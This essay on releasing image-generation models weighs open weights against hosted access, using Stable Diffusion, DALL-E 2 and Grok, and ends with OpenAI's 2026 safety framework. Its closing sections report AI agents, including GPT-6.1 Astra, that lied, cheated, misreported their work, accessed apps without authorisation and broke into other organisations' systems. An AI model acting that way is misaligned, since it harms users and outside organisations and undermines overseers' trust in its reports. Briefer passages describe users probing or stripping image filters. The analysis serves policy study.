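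To answer some questions, researchers need the training data as well as the model. For example, they can learn whether a model exaggerates the bias in its training pictures only by comparing its output with those pictures. Stable Diffusion is unusual in that both the model and its training data are available, so outsiders can check whether it copies training pictures, as OpenAI did privately with its own models.

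Open weights also let people other than the developer decide what a model should draw. A business can fine-tune the model on unreleased designs without sending them to another company. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models can increase competition among firms that build products on them, though not among the few that supply the chips and computing power.

Download figures show how much people use Stable Diffusion, but not how much good it does. Hawkins and colleagues report that its two most popular versions together had about 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. In their Civitai sample, variants for depicting real people made up 8.5% of Stable Diffusion downloads, and variants with openly sexual names made up 3.4%. Other variants made up at least 88%. Some of those can also produce sexual pictures, but deepfakes were clearly a minority use.

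Architects, animators, teachers and advertisers all use image generators, and many of them could have used Midjourney or DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion added what those services could not offer, such as privacy, freedom to alter the model and unlimited pictures at no extra charge. These benefits are real but much harder to count than models of celebrities.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to harm. They define marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older technology. Their test has six steps:

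1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the danger to society.

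Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to fake intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop and later with face-swapping programs. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models made it possible to fine-tune a generator on a particular person and share the result with people who had no technical skill. A hosted service can block such requests, but users can easily remove an open model's filter. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real cases of harm and judged the marginal risk "considerable".

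They also thought it would be hard to defend against, because nobody can recall the models and many run on an ordinary laptop. They considered it more realistic to act against the specialised variants and the websites that spread the pictures.

Civitai's record supports this view. In 2023 David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, criticised the site for lacking safeguards against images of children. Civitai later reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there for making realistic pictures of minors. The thousands of variants depicting adult women stayed up, so the site evidently enforced some of its rules much more strictly than others.

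The result is different for political disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues did not analyse this case themselves, and they judged that the earlier study they reviewed covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added risk. The threat is that someone will mislead voters with a believable false picture, but a propagandist can already mislead them by putting a false caption on a real photograph, and one picture may be enough. Getting many people to see and believe it is harder, and an image generator does not help with that.

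Political fakes are also easier to counter than fake intimate pictures. A politician can deny a fake in public, and reporters can check where she was that day. Most victims of fake intimate pictures have no press office, and such a picture can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

Hosted tools have also narrowed the gap with open models. In 2022, Stable Diffusion let propagandists make pictures of politicians, which DALL-E 2 blocked. By 2026, ChatGPT produced most of the incriminating pictures of candidates that NewsGuard requested. The marginal risk of open models therefore looks smaller for disinformation than for intimate images, and has probably fallen since 2022, though the evidence is limited.

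*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison at the time of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. For example, a test of Stable Diffusion at its release on 22 August 2022 would have missed the effect of DreamBooth, which outside programmers adapted to the model only weeks later.

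### Grok and the limits of hosted access

Keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent abuse. Elon Musk's xAI offers Grok's image generation as a hosted service. *Yapay zekâyla çocuk istismarı içeriklerinde yüzde 40’lık artış* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that Grok generated sexualised images of children at the beginning of 2026, and that after an outcry the platform admitted its safeguards had been inadequate. The article also reports that in February Spanish authorities began examining X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated abuse material.

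xAI had every means of control that OpenAI had with DALL-E 2, yet Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 for intimate fakes on a large scale. The difference between the two cases lies in how well each company used its control, since both kept the model on their own servers.

A carelessly run hosted service may do more damage than an open model, because users don't need a powerful computer or have to install anything. But xAI could tighten Grok's filters after the outcry, while nobody can do the same for the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on people's computers.

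The Grok case also affects the marginal-risk test. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe when comparing them with open ones. Stable Diffusion added a great deal of risk for fake intimate images compared with DALL-E 2, but it would add less compared with a hosted service that had weak safeguards.

### What longer restraint would have required

Google kept Imagen from the general public until February 2024, and OpenAI could have kept its waitlist just as long, but that would not have removed Stable Diffusion from the computers of people who had downloaded it. Longer restraint would have reduced the harm only if other developers had also held back, and many had the means to go ahead because the basic design was already public and training was quickly becoming cheaper.

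The large companies had more influence earlier, through the research they published. Stable Diffusion and LAION-5B both relied on OpenAI's CLIP, and would probably have taken longer to build if OpenAI had kept it private. But DeepFloyd later built a good image generator on Google's T5 language model instead, so withholding CLIP would more likely have delayed open models than prevented them. Withholding it would also have denied researchers a tool with many harmless uses.

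A delay would have helped most if someone had used the time to make the release safer. LAION could have checked its links against the hash lists that child-protection groups already kept. Stability AI and its partners could have removed adult images from the training data for the first public version, as Stability AI later did for version 2.0. That would have made abuse harder for casual users from the start. LAION and Stable Diffusion's developers made these decisions, and a longer waitlist at OpenAI would not have changed them.

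Longer restraint by Google and OpenAI alone would probably have prevented very little of the harm that researchers have since measured. Much of the 2024 growth in celebrity variants on Civitai followed Black Forest Labs' release of Flux, and there is little reason to think that a waitlist at OpenAI or a closed Imagen would have delayed that company. A delay to all open image models could have spared some people for a time, even without new safeguards. If those models and everything built on them had arrived a year later, Civitai would have had only as many celebrity variants at the end of 2024 as it had at the end of 2023.

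## What does the case show about one developer holding back?

OpenAI carefully restricted DALL-E 2 and Google released nothing, yet 138 days after OpenAI's announcement anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable model. Some commentators blame OpenAI for inviting imitation, while others welcome the imitation. It is also possible that OpenAI chose the right kind of release and that the problem was the lack of any rule for other developers.

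### Did OpenAI invite the copy?

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that OpenAI and StabilityAI share responsibility for the harm people do with text-to-image models. They credited OpenAI for its safeguards. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures out of DALL-E 2, and had read posts by Reddit users who tried phrases such as "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts.

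Their complaint was about later models. OpenAI had proved that the idea worked, and its paper described much of the method. They argued that such proof makes imitation easier to fund, because investors no longer have to gamble on whether the model can be built. This would be true even if OpenAI had published no technical details. By their standard, the safeguards on DALL-E 2 failed even if nobody got past them, because another company could offer a similar model without them.

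Casper and colleagues also thought OpenAI should have foreseen this, since others had already imitated GPT-3 with the open language model BLOOM. They complained that OpenAI mentioned the problem only in passing in its system card, the report on the model's risks. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did warn there that the preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology, which is the process Casper and colleagues describe, though it still went ahead with the publicity that created the risk.

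### What Stable Diffusion owed to earlier work

The argument about blame depends on how much Stable Diffusion's developers needed DALL-E 2, and the technical record suggests they needed it very little. Rombach and colleagues first published latent diffusion, the method Stable Diffusion uses, in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The first DALL-E and GLIDE had already shown that a program could generate images from a description. Stable Diffusion also has no equivalent of DALL-E 2's extra CLIP stage.

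The trained models were closer together in time than the papers. In their project's news list, Rombach and colleagues date their text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights to April 2022, the same month as DALL-E 2. They must have begun work on it earlier, so DALL-E 2 can hardly have inspired it. But DALL-E 2 may have influenced the decision to train a better model, Stable Diffusion. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration, and Stable Diffusion's training was short enough that it could have started after April.

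The point about funding fits less well, since Mostaque could begin with his own money.

OpenAI helped Stable Diffusion much more through the research it had released. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues wrote in *Latent Diffusion Models* that their software "builds heavily on OpenAI's ADM codebase", the code for an earlier OpenAI diffusion model, and thanked its makers for publishing it. So OpenAI did contribute to Stable Diffusion, as Casper and colleagues claim, but mostly before it announced DALL-E 2.

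Most of the blame for Stable Diffusion's missing safeguards belongs to its developers and to Stability AI, even though OpenAI's CLIP contributed to the model. CLIP has many harmless uses, and OpenAI could not easily have predicted in 2021 which program someone would build around it. Stable Diffusion's developers knew what they were about to release, and two of them had helped write the December paper, which warned about deepfakes.

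Even a developer's responsibility for its own release is disputed. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought that developers should bear ethical responsibility for misuse of systems they have made public. Holding OpenAI responsible for Stability AI's release would extend that responsibility to a system another company made public.

A reader commented on the post that if OpenAI had decided not to build such a model, someone else would have. Casper and colleagues replied that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and that a delay gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up. A delay can be valuable, but OpenAI's silence would have gained them very little time. Google announced Imagen 47 days after DALL-E 2, and that announcement would have provided the same proof. Midjourney opened its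 beta in July.

Another commenter preferred to regulate what people do with the technology, as governments do with gene editing, and to make creating deepfake pornography a crime. Casper and colleagues wanted regulators to start with the companies that make a breakthrough first, because they are few and easy to find. But a regulator watching only OpenAI and Google would have missed Stable Diffusion, which a university group and a small company built largely from published research.

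### What openness added

The computer scientist Andrew Ng welcomed Stable Diffusion. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, Ng (2022) wrote that the way Stability AI released its model came closer to "open AI" than anything OpenAI had done with DALL-E. He liked to draw pandas for his daughter but had little skill, and now he could ask her what the panda should be doing and show her a generated picture of it. He compared the change to the arrival of ready-mixed paint in tubes, which spared artists from finding and grinding their own minerals.

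Most of this is an argument for image generators in general. Ng wrote that he could make his pandas with either DALL-E or Stable Diffusion. Only uses that a hosted service would prevent or make too expensive can justify publishing the weights, and he mentions two. Developers were already building Stable Diffusion into their own drawing tools, and companies might use it to produce pictures for training other software, such as road scenes for self-driving cars.

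The training pictures are the more convincing example because the numbers are so large. Generating a million pictures with DALL-E 2 would have cost roughly $33,000.

Casper and colleagues rated the benefits much lower. They were not convinced that image generators offered society anything fundamental beyond entertainment, and doubted that entertainment could outweigh the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. A commenter asked whether someone in the 1910s could have similarly dismissed film because of propaganda. The reply was that film had obvious uses in education and communication. But another commenter pointed out that pictures could improve slides and scientific papers. One of the post's writers agreed, and suggested training a model for that purpose on a small collection of scientific graphics, which would make it far less useful for faking photographs.

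Narrow models like these make sense for narrow jobs, but they would not have satisfied illustrators, who may need a picture of a harbour one day and a crowd the next.

Solaiman argues that openness makes a model safer, a claim Ng did not make. A company that develops a model privately draws on few perspectives, so the model is more likely to work badly for people unlike its makers. The companies that can afford to build the largest models are mostly in Western countries but offer them worldwide, and they rarely employ the people most affected. More access lets outsiders examine a system before and after its release.

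Outside researchers found illegal pictures in LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, but only 16 months after the model's release. That delay is a reason to let inspectors examine a model's training data before anyone publishes the weights.

### The case for controlled access

Seven months before Stable Diffusion's release, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the theory behind services such as DALL-E 2. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

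He thought developers needed two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. The second kind stops users from removing those limits by altering the model or rebuilding it from what they can observe. Both are far easier to apply when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

Shevlane was sceptical of publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then either could not use the chatbot at all or found substitute code online and could use it fully. He argued that no amount of information lets people do only good things with such a model. A developer also cannot take information back or stop its first recipients from passing it on.

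Stability AI's researchers-only release went wrong in this way when the weights leaked. OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 2 supports Shevlane's claim that a hosted service lets a developer correct itself, because OpenAI was able to block uploads of faces and later allow them again.

Shevlane took seriously the objection that controlled access gives AI companies too much power. He replied that open release spreads freedom rather than power, because someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say over how anybody else uses it. This reply is strong when applied to deepfakes. If a man makes fake nudes of a former colleague, a rule restricting how he uses the program would help her, but being able to download it herself would not.

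Controlled access gives her a rule, but only the company can write it. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access and require companies to let outside researchers examine a model. For example, the developer could run a researcher's analysis program on the model and return the results without handing over the weights. He also proposed a shared hosting centre for university groups and others who cannot afford to run their own service. For a group like the one in Munich, posting a file is far cheaper than answering millions of prompts.

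None of this existed for DALL-E 2. OpenAI wrote its own content policy, including the ban on political pictures, so the objection about power fully applied to the service people actually used.

The larger difficulty is that a developer can control access only to its own model. Nobody stole DALL-E 2's weights or rebuilt the model from its pictures. OpenAI's controls did what Shevlane wanted, but people got a comparable tool from another developer. Controlled access worked well for running DALL-E 2, but it could not keep the technology out of circulation unless other developers adopted it too.

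### The chance that everyone withholds

A simple calculation shows how quickly that condition becomes hard to meet. Suppose *n* developers can each build a certain model, and each independently decides to keep the weights private with probability *p*. The chance that all of them do so is

P(all withhold) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9, every developer is very likely to hold back. The group is not:

| Developers | Chance that all withhold | Chance if one of them is certain to withhold |
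|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |

The last column shows the effect of one developer becoming certain to withhold. With five developers, this raises the chance that all of them withhold by about seven percentage points, and with ten, by about four. For ten developers to have a 90% chance of all withholding, each would need to be about 99% likely to withhold.

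Restraint may still buy time. If the 10% is each developer's chance of releasing in any one year, the average wait for the first release is

1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years

or about 2.4 years with five developers. If one of the five never releases, the wait grows to 2.9 years, a gain of nearly six months. With ten developers, one firm's complete restraint gains only about five weeks.

The number of developers also grows as researchers publish their methods and costs fall. The strongest version of the complaint about OpenAI's research is that, by publishing CLIP and its diffusion code, OpenAI increased the number of groups that could build an image generator, and so the number that had to agree to hold back.

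The developers' chances of withholding their models were also far from equal in 2022. Mostaque wanted to put the technology in as many hands as possible, so his company's chance of withholding was close to zero. The chance that every developer would withhold was therefore close to zero too, however careful the others were.

### When one release changes the others' decisions

Developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose that once one developer has released a model, each of the others has a 50% chance of following. With five developers, the chance that all withhold is still 59%, because nobody can follow until somebody has released. But if at least one developer releases, the expected number of releases rises from about 1.2 with independent decisions to about 3.1.

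Fear of a rival can change what developers do before anyone releases a model. If each developer expects the others to release and so becomes less careful itself, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance that all five withhold drops from 59% to 33%. Altman's October 2022 email about publishing a language model before Stability AI did shows this kind of thinking.

Stable Diffusion probably hastened the end of DALL-E 2's waitlist, but OpenAI did not publish the model's weights, and Google kept Imagen closed for well over a year. A developer can loosen one restriction after a rival's release and keep others, and a calculation with only two choices leaves out that possibility.

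Links between developers can also help. If all five obeyed one rule that had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all withheld would be 90% instead of 59%. It would still be 90% with ten or twenty developers. A law could work like this, as could an agreement that companies had good reason to keep. The calculation supports common rules more than asking each company to be a little more careful on its own.

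### Do frontier models give a developer more time?

The most capable language models of 2026 differ from Stable Diffusion in two ways that make restraint more effective. They cost far more to train than Stable Diffusion's $600,000, so fewer organisations can build one. They are also harder to run. Stable Diffusion ran on a gaming computer, but Solaiman notes that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to support large and powerful models. If someone published the weights of such a model, few people could run it at home, though companies with servers could offer it to everyone else.

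A high training cost gives the leading developer only a temporary head start. Stable Diffusion came out four and a half months after DALL-E 2, and an open copy of Imagen's design came out about eleven months after Imagen. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman said that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

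He also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness and needed a different open-source strategy, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that this was not its highest priority. A little over two years after Stable Diffusion, an open competitor had again made OpenAI's leaders reconsider what to keep private. A remark in an online question session is much weaker evidence than a decision, but it suggests that developers do not make these choices independently of one another.

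If a frontier developer withholds a model that others will soon match, it gains roughly as much time as its lead. Four months might be enough to fix a serious security flaw that the model has exposed, if the developer warns the right people, but it is not long enough to pass a law.

### Promises that depend on a rival

In 2022 neither Google nor OpenAI had said what it would do if a competitor released a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI has since given a written answer in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems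 without human help. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also judge whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

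The clause openly makes one developer's restraint depend on another's. That is a weakness if the aim is to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because one careless company could lead the others to lower their standards to just above its own. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. But the clause offers no protection against a company that has made no promise.

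The clause is still better than what happened in 2022, when OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waitlist and left outsiders to guess whether Stable Diffusion was the reason. A company that followed the clause would have to say so if it was responding to a rival's release.

The framework would probably not have applied to DALL-E 2 anyway. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fake intimate pictures can ruin a person's life, but they fall far below that threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with lesser harms, but its most explicit promises to hold back apply to disasters. Fortune also reported criticism that the framework's 2025 version had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

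Developers can also change the promises themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that its new model Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise rules it wrote before it had such a model, but it was revising the strictest ones just as they were about to constrain it.

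Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that money to improve its model or lower its price.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*.

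By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the New York Times for much the same explanation. OpenAI still had newer products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before.

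So a leading developer can hold back a nearly finished model in a competitive market without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI was still doing so seven weeks later, on 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also wrote that its releases had slowed because it had paused some internal training and now required stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended.

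OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra were different from those of 2022. Back then, OpenAI and Google had worried mainly about what users would do with an image generator, and holding back prevented less of that harm once Stable Diffusion was available. With Astra, the danger lay in the model's own behaviour. If an AI agent opens accounts or files without its user's authorisation, that agent causes the damage, and a rival's equally unreliable agent doesn't reduce it. OpenAI therefore had much the same reason to wait whatever its competitors released.

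It also had a commercial reason. Few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work. A company loses some customers by banning pictures of celebrities, but it could lose far more by shipping an unreliable agent. Holding back for this reason should be easier to sustain than holding back mainly to protect strangers.

For the same reason, the Astra decision is a poor test of the clause about rivals. OpenAI explained the decision by its own standards and did not have to choose between keeping a safeguard and matching a less careful competitor. The closest parallel to 2022 would be a case where OpenAI had a reliable model that was dangerous if misused, such as one that can plan cyberattacks, and a similar model was free to download. OpenAI could then argue that its limits no longer prevented much harm, as it could have argued about DALL-E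 2's waitlist.

Outside rules for all developers were still at an early stage in 2026. In its May announcement, OpenAI introduced a separate document explaining how its safety practices fit California's frontier AI law and a European code of practice. In September the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, The Citizen reported. Casper and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this agency take on the companies behind new AI systems. They also warned that it usually acts only after harm has happened, and the 2026 investigation became public after companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' websites.
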